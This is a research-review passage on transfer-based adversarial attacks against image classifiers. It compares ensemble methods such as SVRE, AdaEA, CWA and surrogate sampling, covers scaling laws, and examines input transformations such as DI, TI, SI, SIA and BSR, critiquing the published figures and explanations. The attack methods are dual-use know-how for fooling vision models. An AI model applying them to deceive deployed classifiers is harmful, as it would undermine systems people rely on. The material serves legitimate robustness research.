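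Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, ran MI-FGSM on four convolutional surrogates and tested the images on two other convolutional networks and two transformers. The attack success rate ranged from 72.4% with the weakest fusion rule to 82.3% with the strongest. Attacking the surrogates one after another, without fusing them, reached 85.2%, and shuffling their order raised this to 87.8%. The roughly ten-point gap between fusion rules is larger than many of the gains reported for more elaborate methods, so comparisons between papers that use different rules mean little.

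### When gradients conflict

Gradient conflict occurs when the surrogates' gradients partly cancel as the attacker averages them. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +0.5 on surrogate A and −0.4 on surrogate B. The average is +0.05, so an attack that uses only the sign brightens the pixel by a full step, which strengthens the attack against A and weakens it against B. Different networks' gradients are almost orthogonal, so the gradients of any two surrogates probably have opposite signs on nearly half of the pixels.

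Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy called gradient alignment. For each surrogate, they computed the cosine between its gradient and the mean gradient of the others. If the cosine was negative, they subtracted the part of the surrogate's gradient that pointed against that mean. This required no extra gradients and improved each fusion rule by 1.3 to 1.9 points.

**Variance reduction.** SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble) adapts a technique for training models on random batches of data. Each update has three stages:

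1. Compute every surrogate's gradient at the current image x, and average them into ḡ.
2. Starting from x, take a series of small trial steps. For each one, pick a surrogate k at random and follow ∇Jₖ(x̃) − ∇Jₖ(x) + ḡ, where x̃ is the trial image so far.
3. Accumulate the trial directions with momentum, and use the result to update the real image.

The subtraction removes whatever was peculiar to surrogate k at the starting point. Averaged over the random choice of k, the expression in stage 2 equals the ensemble's gradient at the trial image, so the attacker can take trial steps without computing every surrogate's gradient at each one. Even so, with four surrogates, 16 trial steps and two gradients per trial step, one update takes 36 gradient evaluations, compared with four for plain averaging.

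**Adaptive weights.** AdaEA, from Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, gives more weight to surrogates whose gradients also work on the others. It takes a test step along each surrogate's gradient and measures the loss of every surrogate on the result. Let sₖᵢ be surrogate k's loss after the step made with surrogate i. The score of surrogate i is

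ρᵢ = β · (average of sₖᵢ / sₖₖ over all other surrogates k)

The ratio compares the damage that i's step does to k with the damage that k's own step does. A softmax turns the scores into weights for averaging the logits. The parameter β, set to 10, controls how strongly the weights favour the best surrogates.

AdaEA then filters the gradient pixel by pixel. At each pixel, the red, green and blue gradients form a vector, and AdaEA computes the average cosine between the surrogates' vectors. If the average is −0.3 or lower, AdaEA sets that pixel's gradient to zero. With four surrogates, each update takes eight gradient evaluations and another 16 forward passes, which classify an image without computing a gradient.

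**Common weaknesses.** CWA (common weakness attack), from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, looks for an image near which every surrogate has a weak point. Let oᵢ be the point closest to x that is best for the attacker on surrogate i. CWA aims to minimise the average of

Lᵢ(oᵢ) + ½ (x − oᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − oᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the attacker's loss, which is lower when the attack works better, and Hᵢ is the matrix of its second derivatives at oᵢ. The second term is small when the surrogates' best points lie close to x, or when the loss is flat around those points.

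For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Hᵢ has about 23 billion entries, so CWA never computes it. Instead, it moves the image a little along each surrogate's gradient in turn and treats the total movement as one gradient. After a small step of size β along the first gradient g₁, the second surrogate's gradient is roughly g₂ plus a change proportional to β. Averaged over both orders, this extra term is (β/2) · ∇(g₁ · g₂), which moves the image towards places where the two gradients point in more similar directions. The same effect may help explain why attacking surrogates in sequence did so well in Zhang's experiment. To find flat regions, CWA also takes a preliminary step in the direction that weakens the attack, which roughly doubles the computation to two gradients per surrogate.

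### Plain averaging is hard to beat with four surrogates

The 2026 benchmark used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates for untargeted attacks. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also compared the methods using four surrogates. It ran untargeted attacks of ten steps with ε = 16 and timed the methods on 1,000 images.

| Method | Gradients per update | Benchmark, all 13 models (%) | Benchmark, without the four surrogates (%) | Yang and colleagues, eight unseen models (%) | Minutes |
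|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4 | 66.8 | 52.2 | 45.2 | 5.4 |
| SVRE | 36 with 16 trial steps | 66.2 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| AdaEA | 8, plus 16 forward passes | 67.1 | 52.6 | 45.8 | 53.2 |
| CWA | about 8 | 59.7 | 43.2 | 46.5 | 11.5 |

Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that methods that adapt the weights or regularise the gradients outperform plain averaging. AdaEA's lead of 0.3 points is negligible with 1,000 images, and both SVRE and CWA do worse than plain averaging. Most of the methods fool the four surrogates almost every time, so the average success rate measures transfer better when the surrogates are excluded. Excluding them widens CWA's deficit from seven points to nine.

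The evidence on SVRE is inconsistent. In Yang's tests, it beat plain averaging by 11 points but took more than eight times as long. In tests by Chen and colleagues, both methods scored 46.4% on ImageNet, but with MI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, SVRE scored 23.0%, against 37.1% for averaging. Chen and colleagues used only four trial steps per update, which may have been too few.

AdaEA's gains depend on which surrogates the attacker combines. Chen and colleagues used two convolutional networks and two small transformers, and AdaEA raised success from 26.6% to 45.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.4% to 49.4% on ImageNet. With three convolutional surrogates on CIFAR-10, AdaEA gained only 6 points against convolutional targets and 3 against transformers, compared with 11 and 27 for the mixed ensemble. The benchmark's four surrogates were all convolutional, so AdaEA had less conflict between them to resolve.

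CWA may have needed more than the ten steps it ran in the benchmark. It fooled three surrogates, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, on at least 99.9% of images but a fourth, ResNet-50, on only 87.1%, which suggests that the search had not finished.

### Do larger ensembles need cleverer methods?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from that of the 2016 experiments, reached the opposite conclusion about plain averaging in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They ran targeted attacks with far more surrogates, up to 64, and measured the length of the averaged gradient after ten steps with 1 to 30 surrogates. As the ensemble grew, the gradient shrank towards zero under MI-FGSM, which they describe as complete stagnation, but not under SVRE or CWA. They suggest that ordinary networks' gradients point in roughly random directions, so they cancel when averaged.

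MI-FGSM's success rate kept rising with the number of surrogates in the same study, although it stayed below that of the other methods, so "stagnation" is too strong a word. MI-FGSM rescales every gradient before using it, so a short gradient doesn't shorten the step. The damage comes from the step's direction, because small remainders decide the sign wherever the surrogates' gradients nearly cancel out. Random directions alone can't explain a gradient close to zero, since the average of 30 orthogonal gradients of equal length is still 18% as long as each of them. Part of the shrinkage may occur because the attack has reached a point where the average loss can't improve further.

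Ensemble size alone does not explain why the two studies disagree. Yang's team also ran untargeted MI-FGSM attacks with plain averaging, and success kept rising, from 72.6% with four surrogates to 93.2% with 20.

The attacker's goal is a more likely explanation. An untargeted attack can cross any boundary, so even a weak shared direction may be enough. A targeted attack has to hit a much smaller region, and surrogates that pull in different directions make that region harder to find. But Liu and colleagues also used half the benchmark's perturbation budget, four times as many steps and a much more varied set of surrogates. No experiment here changes only the goal, so this explanation remains a guess.

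For untargeted attacks, adding surrogates is a better use of computing time than SVRE. With four surrogates from Yang's pool of 20, SVRE reached 79.8% in about 37 minutes. Plain averaging over all 20 takes five times as long as averaging over four, or about 27 minutes, and reached 93.2%.

### The scaling law

Liu and colleagues found that success grows with the logarithm of the number of surrogates T:

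success rate = α log T + C

If one surrogate gives a 10% attack success rate and each doubling of the ensemble adds ten points, two surrogates give 20%, 16 give 50% and 64 give 70%. Going from 10% to 20% takes one extra surrogate, while going from 60% to 70% takes 32.

The experiments used random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 models, drawn from 64 pretrained ImageNet classifiers of many designs. They covered 100 photographs and five chosen labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird). The attack combined CWA with random changes to the image's frequencies, and ran for 40 steps with perturbations limited to ε = 8/255. The seven target networks, which included Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts, came from families not in the ensemble. For a given label, the slope α depended only on the target's design, while C varied with the label, the target and the attack's settings.

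The straight lines fit fairly well. Their mean squared errors correspond to a typical miss of five or six percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce with 100 images. The success of small ensembles varied a great deal with the choice of surrogates, so the law describes an average over many ensembles and predicts the success of any particular one poorly. The law must also break down eventually because success can't exceed 100%, a limit it would reach at 512 surrogates in the example above. For untargeted attacks, success soon approached 100% with larger budgets, so the researchers had to cut the budget to ε = 2/255 to see the trend.

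The law is an empirical fit, but the same paper also proves a separate theorem about very large ensembles. Suppose the T surrogates are independent draws from the population of models the attacker wants to fool. The best image for the ensemble then approaches the best image for the population at a rate of 1/√T. The remaining gap in loss is about D/(2T), where D is the number of colour values in the image. For a 224 by 224 image and 64 surrogates, that gap is about 1,200, while the losses in the experiments were around 10 or less, so the theorem is not useful for ensembles of this size.

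Its main assumption also fails, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. All the networks were public models trained on ImageNet, so they are not independent. The 64 surrogates include eight RegNets and seven VGGs, for example. If every pair of surrogates had a correlation of r, an ensemble of T would reduce random variation only as much as

T / (1 + (T − 1)r)

independent surrogates. With an invented correlation of 0.1, 64 surrogates would be worth about nine independent ones, and no ensemble could be worth more than ten. New designs or training data may therefore be more useful than another relative of a network that is already in the ensemble.

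Forty steps with 64 surrogates require at least 2,560 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 40 for the benchmark's plain averaging. Each frequency-altered copy of the image also requires a separate gradient, which multiplies the total.

### Using a few surrogates at a time

An attacker can use just some of the available surrogates at each step. Yang's Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) draws a few at random from a larger pool at each step, averages their logits and makes an ordinary MI-FGSM update.

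| Attack with ten steps | Gradients per image | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 surrogates at every step | 40 | 72.6 |
| SEA, 4 drawn from 20 at each step | 40 | 88.4 |
| All 20 surrogates at every step | 200 | 93.2 |

For the same number of gradients, rotating the surrogates adds almost 16 points and achieves most of the gain from using all 20. A smaller test against four defended models more clearly separates the effect of including another surrogate from the effect of using it at every step. Three fixed surrogates reached 30.8%, drawing three out of four at each step reached 35.1%, and using all four every time reached 35.2%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from including the fourth surrogate in some of the steps.

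Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to greater diversity between successive steps, but the similarity they measured barely changed, from 0.0023 to 0.0022. Momentum is a simpler explanation, because surrogates that appear at different steps still contribute to the same running sum, much as small random batches of data do in training.

With four surrogates per step, success rose quickly as the pool grew from 4 to 20 surrogates and more slowly from 20 to 40. The rise could have slowed even if the extra surrogates were equally useful. In ten steps, an attack that draws four at a time uses on average about 18 different surrogates from a pool of 20 and about 26 from a pool of 40, so doubling the pool adds only about eight to the number used. Success was also already close to 90%, which left little room for improvement, and the logarithmic law predicts a smaller gain from each added surrogate.

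The attacker can also avoid using the same surrogate twice. With a pool of 20 and two surrogates per step, ten steps use each surrogate once. This took 20 gradients per image and reached 85.5%, compared with 83.5% when surrogates could repeat. A method that learned which surrogates to select reached 83.0%.

*X-Transfer Attacks*, by Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), did get some benefit from choosing surrogates deliberately. It attacks CLIP encoders, networks trained to match pictures with captions, and it makes one perturbation that works on any image, so its figures aren't comparable with those above. The method treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best slot machine by trying several. At each step it picks the encoders with the highest scores on

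Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Rᵢ is a running average of how strongly encoder i still resists the perturbation, nᵢ is how many times the method has picked it, and n is the total number of picks. The first term favours encoders that are hard to fool, and the second favours those the method has rarely picked.

With a pool of 16 encoders, the bandit reached an average success rate of 69.2%, random selection 66.9% and a single fixed encoder 48.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from rotating the encoders, and the bandit added only about two points. Picking one encoder per step did about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8. Doubling the pool to 32 encoders raised success to 73.6%, and doubling it again to 64 raised it only to 75.6%, although Huang and colleagues also doubled the number of encoders per step each time.

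### Many surrogates from one network

An attacker with few suitable networks can make variants of one. Ghost Networks randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals (dropout) and perturbs its skip connections, the shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. Each step can use a new variant while computing only one gradient, and no training is necessary. More Bayesian Attack (MBA) fine-tunes the surrogate once to estimate a distribution of plausible weights, then draws networks from it. Each step requires one gradient per sampled network.

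MBA was the best ensemble method in the benchmark, with an average of 74.1%. When the four surrogates are excluded from the average, it scored 63.0%, almost 11 points more than plain averaging. It also beat plain averaging against all four transformers, with 53.7% compared with 32.2% on ViT, although the surrogates were convolutional. Using many slightly different networks may help identify directions that work only because of one particular set of weights, even when the networks share a design.

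Ghost Networks came last, with 43.9%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity among its variants. But the comparison is probably unfair. Ghost Networks fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images but Inception-v3 on only 51.6%, which suggests that its variants all came from ResNet-50. If so, it added more than five points to the 38.3% that MI-FGSM averages on ResNet-50 alone.

Variants can also supplement a real ensemble. When Yang and colleagues applied Ghost Networks to their four surrogates, average success rose from 45.2% to 53.3%, and attack time rose from 5.4 to 7.2 minutes. SVRE gained another three points on the same targets but took 46.4 minutes.

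## Why does resizing, shifting or rotating the image help?

An attacker with only one surrogate can vary the image instead of the network. At each step, the attacker transforms the current adversarial image, for example by resizing it, and computes the surrogate's gradient on the transformed copy. The attacker then uses that gradient to update the untransformed image, which is the only version the target receives.

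### An average over transformed copies

Gu and colleagues write this family of attacks as a single problem. For a perturbation δ and a random transformation T, the attacker tries to

maximise E_T[J(T(x + δ), y)] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where E_T is the average over random draws of T. The attacker estimates it from one or a few draws per step. The limit ε applies to the original pixels, before any transformation.

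To update those pixels, the attacker has to trace the gradient back through the transformation. Resizing, shifting and rotating are all linear, which means that each pixel of the copy is a fixed weighted sum of original pixels. The copy is therefore Ax + b, where the matrix A contains the weights and b contains any constant values, such as a black border. By the chain rule, the gradient for the original image is

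Aᵀ · ∇J(T(x))

The transposed matrix Aᵀ sends the gradient at each pixel of the copy back to the original pixels used to compute that pixel, with the same weights. If the copy is shifted five pixels to the right, its gradient moves five pixels back to the left. Gradients on a black border disappear because no original pixel affects the border.

Resizing might stretch a row of two pixels, a and b, to three pixels with values a, (a + b)/2 and b. If the surrogate's gradient on those three is (0.4, −0.2, 0.6), the gradient on the original pixels is 0.4 + (−0.2)/2 = 0.3 for a and 0.6 + (−0.2)/2 = 0.5 for b.

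Some transformations have no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds its values, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by computing the gradient on the compressed copy and applying it to the original image as if compression had changed nothing.

### The same average for a different purpose

Averaging over transformations did not begin as a way to fool unseen models. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted adversarial images and objects that a known classifier would misread from many viewpoints. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when a camera sees them from a new angle or in different light. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), maximises

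E_T[log P(target label | T(x′))] − λ · E_T[distance between T(x′) and T(x)]

The second term replaces the fixed limit ε. It keeps the transformed images close together in a colour space that roughly matches human vision, and λ sets the term's weight.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" applies random rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise to flat images. An Inception-v3 network gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time across 1,000 images, each tested under 1,000 random transformations. The paper then treats the rendering of a 3D object as the transformation and optimises the pattern on the object's surface. The classifier labelled 82 of 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle and only two as a turtle.

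All these results are for the classifier used to make the perturbation, so they don't measure transfer between models. In EOT, the attack must work under the transformations themselves, whereas a transfer attack uses transformations only as a stand-in for models that the attacker can't see. The target model may never resize or rotate its input.

Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. A transfer attacker with a fixed perturbation budget can't enlarge the perturbation, so using a wider range may weaken the attack on the surrogate.

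### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues' input diversity (DI) method transforms the image with probability 0.5 at each step. The transformation resizes a 299 by 299 image to a random size from 299 to just under 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black 330 by 330 square. The object grows by up to 10% and moves by up to 31 pixels. There are more than 10,000 combinations of size and position, but each step uses only one, so DI computes no more gradients than the attack it is added to.

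Xie and colleagues took random resizing and padding from a defence, where it had protected classifiers by making many adversarial images harmless. The attacker trains the perturbation on resized and padded copies, which are the cases where it would otherwise fail.

The table gives the average success rate on the three other normally trained networks in their test, with ε = 15.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM (%) | I-FGSM with DI (%) | MI-FGSM (%) | MI-FGSM with DI (%) |
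|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 11.8 | 28.2 | 32.9 | 57.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 15.4 | 31.8 | 41.4 | 62.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 17.5 | 38.5 | 45.7 | 65.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 45.5 | 76.7 |

DI more than doubled the success of I-FGSM and added 20 to 31 points to MI-FGSM. Success on the surrogate itself fell by at most 2.3 points. Adversarially trained targets remained much harder to fool, and attacks built on a single surrogate fooled the most resistant one on at most 19% of images.

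In tests on ensembles, raising the probability of transforming the image increased the attack's success on unseen networks and lowered it on the surrogates. Even a small probability brought much of the increase on unseen networks while lowering success on the surrogates only slightly.

### One blurred gradient for many shifts

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the translation-invariant method (TI). It starts from a weighted average of the loss over shifted copies of the image, with smaller weights for larger shifts. Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and computing 225 gradients at every step would be slow.

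Let Tᵢⱼ shift the image by i and j pixels, and let wᵢⱼ be its weight. Passing each gradient back through its shift gives

Σ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(∇J(Tᵢⱼ(x)))

Dong and colleagues then assume that the gradient on a slightly shifted image is almost the same as on the original:

∇J(Tᵢⱼ(x)) ≈ ∇J(x)

With this approximation, all 225 terms are shifted versions of one gradient. Their weighted sum is a convolution, W ∗ ∇J(x), the same operation photo editors use to blur a picture, so the attacker only has to compute one gradient and blur it.

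Suppose the gradient across a row of five pixels is (0.1, 0.9, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the blur gives half the weight to a pixel and a quarter to each neighbour. The middle value becomes 0.225 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.125. Its sign has changed, so the attack now brightens that pixel along with its neighbours. The finished perturbation therefore has broad patches instead of fine grain.

The approximation is doubtful. To support it, Dong and colleagues showed that the average loss of four networks hardly changed when they shifted 1,000 images by up to ten pixels. But a stable loss implies something different about the gradient. If a network responded identically to an image and its shifted copy, the gradient would move along with the image:

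∇J(Tᵢⱼ(x)) = Tᵢⱼ(∇J(x))

Shifting the gradient back would then return the original gradient in every term, so averaging the terms would not blur it. Both equations can hold only if the gradient is so smooth that shifting it makes little difference. TI is therefore better understood as a filter on the perturbation than as a fast way to compute the average over shifts.

The filter works well against defended models. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it raised the average success of MI-FGSM across eight defences from 14.5% to 29.5%. Gains on normally trained networks were less even, ranging from 2 to 5 points on three newer networks and from 10 to 13 on VGG-16 and an older ResNet-152. These tests used a narrower 7-by-7-pixel blur. Adding TI to an attack that already included DI sometimes reduced success on normal networks, for example from 77.8% to 73.9% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and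 Inception-v4 as the target.

### Dimmed copies and "model augmentation"

The scale-invariant method (SI) of Lin and colleagues scales the image's pixel values, which changes its brightness but not its geometry. At each step, the attacker averages five gradients, one from the original image and one from each of four copies with every pixel value divided by 2, 4, 8 or 16.

Lin and colleagues tested SI on top of NI-FGSM, a variant of MI-FGSM that computes the gradient after a small step along the accumulated momentum. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding SI raised the attack's success rate from 52.6% to 76.0% on Inception-v4 and from 41.0% to 67.6% on ResNet-101.

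The argument for the method starts from a formal definition of model augmentation. A transformation T is loss-preserving if J(T(x), y) ≈ J(x, y) for any image x, and applying T to the input of a model f gives the augmented model f′(x) = f(T(x)). Several such transformations therefore give the attacker a small ensemble from one model, without training or downloading others.

Lin and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 clean images by factors from 0.1 to 1.3 and found that the average loss of four networks stayed nearly constant, which is evidence that dimming preserves the loss. The darkest copy in the attack uses a factor of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below that range. They don't know why networks tolerate dimming, but suggest that batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that rescales their internal signals, may be the reason.

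Taken literally, the loss-preserving condition would make the method useless. If the copy and the original had the same loss for every possible image, they would also have the same gradient, and averaging identical gradients changes nothing. TI has the same problem.

The word "approximately" avoids the problem, because functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. A very narrow ripple 0.01 high changes the loss by at most 0.01 but can change the gradient greatly. A useful transformation should therefore preserve the network's predictions on clean images but change its response to small perturbations. The experiments fit this description, since shifting or dimming clean images barely changed the loss, while random resizing often stopped adversarial images from fooling the network.

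### Does a transformed image act like a new model?

The argument for ensembles may apply here too, since averaging over transformed copies should cancel quirks that depend on the image's exact size, position or brightness. But the copies all go through the same weights, so they probably share many quirks.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* that the usual image copies are too similar. They split images into frequencies, from low ones that carry broad shapes to high ones that carry fine detail, and mapped how strongly each affects the loss. The maps differed clearly between networks. Averaging over dimmed copies, or over copies mixed with a little of another image, did not produce a map that covered those of the other networks.

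Their own transformation adds noise to the image and multiplies each frequency by a random factor near 1. Its average map covered nearly all of the others, and the attack beat earlier ones by 6 to 12 points on normally trained networks. This supports the idea that copies work as substitute models, and that more varied substitutes work better. However, the maps were compared by eye, and the added noise could also have helped by smoothing the gradient.

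Yun and colleagues tested variety more directly. They started with an attack that averages over 15 copies of the image per step, made by resizing, shifting, dimming and mixing in other images. It succeeded 83.4% of the time on average against 11 unseen networks. Using 165 copies raised this to 87.9%, while an attack that drew on 33 kinds of transformation reached 91.9% with 30 copies.

The correlation formula for ensembles predicts this pattern. If the quirks of any two copies had a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, 15 copies would be equivalent to 1.9 independent models, and 165 copies to 2.0. More copies of the same kind add almost nothing, but new kinds of transformation can help by lowering the correlation.

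### Does averaging smooth a noisy gradient?

Another explanation, which doesn't involve substitute models, is that the surrogate's loss may have many small bumps that make its gradient at one point a poor guide to the wider slope. Averaging gradients over nearby images smooths out these bumps. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) proposed this explanation in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They tested it by averaging gradients over copies of the image with random Gaussian noise added, which improved transfer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

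They also noticed that transfer between two networks depends on the direction. A multi-step attack made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, but one made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9%. Similarity between two networks is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the gap by itself. DenseNet-121 isn't unusually hard to fool, because attacks made on ResNet-18 fooled it 49.2% of the time. VGG-13 was a poor surrogate for networks outside its own family, which a bumpier loss would explain under the smoothing account.

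Yun and colleagues formalize this account by proving that averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 limits how fast it changes. The averaged gradient changes by at most I · √(2/π), or about 0.8 · I, per unit of distance, where I is the steepest slope of the loss.

A V-shaped loss, J = I · |x|, shows why. Its gradient jumps from −I to I at the bottom of the V. With noise of standard deviation σ, the averaged gradient instead passes gradually from one value to the other, and its steepest change is I · √(2/π)/σ. More noise therefore makes the gradient steadier. (For general σ, the paper states a limit that shrinks with σ². The V-shaped loss breaks that limit when σ is above 1, but the direction of the effect is correct.)

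The theorems cover smoothly distributed noise added to the image. Resizing, shifting and dimming aren't noise of this kind, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm the theorems' conditions for the transformations they used. They therefore measured how steady the gradients were during attacks on Inception-v3, using the cosine between successive gradients. Attacks with steadier gradients tended to transfer better, and the researchers' two strongest combinations of transformations had steadier gradients than every other attack except one with added Gaussian noise. This is a correlation across a modest number of attacks, and a good set of substitute models could also produce steady gradients.

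Averaging over noise makes the gradient change less from one image to the next, while the blur in TI makes it change less from one pixel to the next.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren et al., 2020) describes overfitting in terms of interactions between pixels. If changing pixel a alone raises the attack's score by 1, changing pixel b alone raises it by 1, and changing both raises it by 5, their interaction is the extra 3. A perturbation that depends on many such interactions is finely tuned to one network and is likely to fail on another.

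In their tests on ResNets and DenseNets, perturbations with weaker interactions did transfer better, and penalising interactions during the attack improved transfer. They also prove that noise averaging tends to weaken interactions and that momentum usually does. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) links weak interactions to networks that spread their predictions evenly over the wrong labels, but it relies on two assumptions to connect this to transfer. Weak interactions may be a consequence of smoothing, so they aren't clearly a rival explanation.

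### Does moving the image spread the perturbation?

Dong and colleagues had another reason for shifting the image. They drew attention maps, which show which parts of an image most affect a network's answer. The maps of three normally trained networks looked alike, but those of four defended models highlighted different regions. A perturbation concentrated on the region that matters most to the surrogate could therefore miss the region that a defended model relies on. Shifting the image during the attack should spread the perturbation more widely.

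TI's larger gains against defended models fit this account, but its shifts are too small for the explanation to work. A seven-pixel shift is about 2% of the width of a 299-pixel image, which is too little to reach a different part of most objects. In practice, TI also only blurs the gradient.

A simpler explanation is that the blur removes fine detail that defended models hardly respond to. Long and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarially trained networks are less sensitive to high-frequency perturbations but still vulnerable to low-frequency ones. Dong and colleagues themselves mention that the gradients of defended models follow visible shapes, while those of normal networks look noisy.

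The attention account is more plausible for transformations that rearrange the image. One method cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports that the method's designers attribute its success to the greater variety of attention maps it produces.

### Telling the accounts apart

Other measurements by Yun and colleagues show which properties occur together. They started with a combination of DI, TI and SI on Inception-v3 and added one more transformation at a time. The accuracy column shows how often Inception-v3 still recognised clean images when only the added transformation was applied.

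| Added transformation | Accuracy on transformed clean images (%) | Cosine with other networks' gradients | Success on unseen networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 0.573 | 81.8 |
| Shuffled colour channels | 94.0 | 0.576 | 84.8 |
| Greyscale | 86.6 | 0.569 | 87.0 |
| Sharpening | 69.5 | 0.548 | 80.1 |
| Repainting in the style of a Picasso self-portrait | 24.4 | 0.554 | 73.5 |

Transformations that made clean images hard to recognise reduced transfer, as model augmentation predicts. However, greyscale disturbed the network more than shuffled colours did and also helped more, so the mildest change was not the best. This fits the idea that a copy should keep its label but change the network's response. Greyscale also doubled the number of copies per step from five to ten, which might explain some of its benefit, but doubling the copies in the 15-copy attack had brought no gain.

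The cosine column is harder to reconcile with model augmentation. If greyscale copies made the surrogate behave more like an average network, its gradient should align better with those of other networks, but the alignment fell slightly. But the measurement covers only clean images, not the later steps of an attack. All five rows also include DI, TI and SI, so we can't tell from the table what those three contribute.

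The smoothness of a surrogate's loss and the similarity of its gradients to those of other networks can change in opposite directions, so researchers need to measure both. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) measured them for surrogates trained on adversarial examples. Training with weak perturbations quickly made the loss smoother, while gradient similarity slowly declined.

To test whether smoothing or model augmentation explains the benefit, researchers could add Gaussian noise until the gradients were as steady as those from a varied set of transformations, then compare the two attacks on unseen networks. Equal success rates would support smoothing, while model augmentation would be the better explanation if the transformations did better. For TI, researchers could compute all 225 shifted gradients and compare the resulting attack with one that uses the blur. If the blur worked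 at least as well, that would suggest the method doesn't work because of the shifts themselves.

If model augmentation is the explanation, a transformation should also help less when training has made the surrogate insensitive to it. Yun and colleagues came close to testing this on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with random flips, random crops, both or neither, and then used the same operations in the attack. They found no clear connection between the training and the success of the attack. Using both operations in the attack usually worked best, regardless of how the networks had been trained.

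## Which image transformations transfer best?

DI and its early successors apply one change to the whole image. Newer attacks change parts of the image separately, warp it, or use many kinds of transformation at once. They transfer much better than DI, but most of them also compute many more gradients per step, which explains part of their advantage.

### From the whole image to its blocks

*Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) reported that transformations that changed an image more visibly seemed to transfer better. The change was measured with LPIPS, which compares two images by a network's internal activations and is 0 for identical images. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, shifting scored about 0.25, and TI, the attack based on shifting, succeeded on 57.4% of images. Dimming scored 0.48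 and succeeded on 79.3%. Admix, which dims the image and adds a faint picture from another class, scored 0.73 and succeeded on 83.6%.

This is weak evidence that variety helps, because Admix used 15 copies per step and dimming used five, so Admix also computed three times as many gradients. TI only blurs a gradient and never shifts the image during the attack, so the LPIPS score of a shifted copy is irrelevant to it.

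Their structure invariant attack (SIA) makes the copies more varied by treating each part of the image differently:

1. Split the current adversarial image at random into 3 × 3 blocks.
2. Pick a random transformation for each block and apply it to that block alone.
3. Repeat this to make 20 copies, and average their gradients.
4. Use the average in an ordinary MI-FGSM update of the untransformed image.

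Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, list ten transformations: vertical and horizontal shifts, vertical and horizontal flips, rotation, dimming, noise, resizing, frequency changes and dropout. Choosing one for each of nine image blocks gives a billion possible combinations. Rotation is always by 180 degrees, so that a block loses no pixels. The blocks stay in place, so a dog's body remains between its head and its tail. Wang, Zhang and Zhang argue that people and networks need this arrangement to recognise the object.

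Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into a 2 × 2 grid of blocks, shuffles them and rotates each by a random angle of up to 24 degrees. Like SIA, it averages gradients over 20 transformed copies.

If the arrangement were essential, BSR should do worse than SIA, but the results are mixed. Zhu and colleagues ran both attacks on ten surrogates, and BSR had the higher average on seven of them. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026), each attack led on two of four surrogates. On Inception-v3, BSR led by 6.5 points in the first study, while SIA led by 3.3 in the second. A gap of a few points on one surrogate is therefore not enough to rank these attacks.

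### Bending the image and changing the viewpoint

Elastic warping moves a set of control points in random directions and stretches the image smoothly between them, so one part of an object grows while another shrinks. The deformation-constrained warping attack (DeCoWA) limits the warp so that the object stays recognisable. According to Wang and colleagues, the varied local detail it produces helps imitate how different models rely on different regions of the image.

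The limit seems to matter. Liang and colleagues tuned two unconstrained warps with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. A warp with a 3 × 3 grid of control points stayed below 75% on average, and one that moved every pixel separately stayed below 70%. DeCoWA reached 77.2% on the same eight models. (All averages from this study include the surrogate.)

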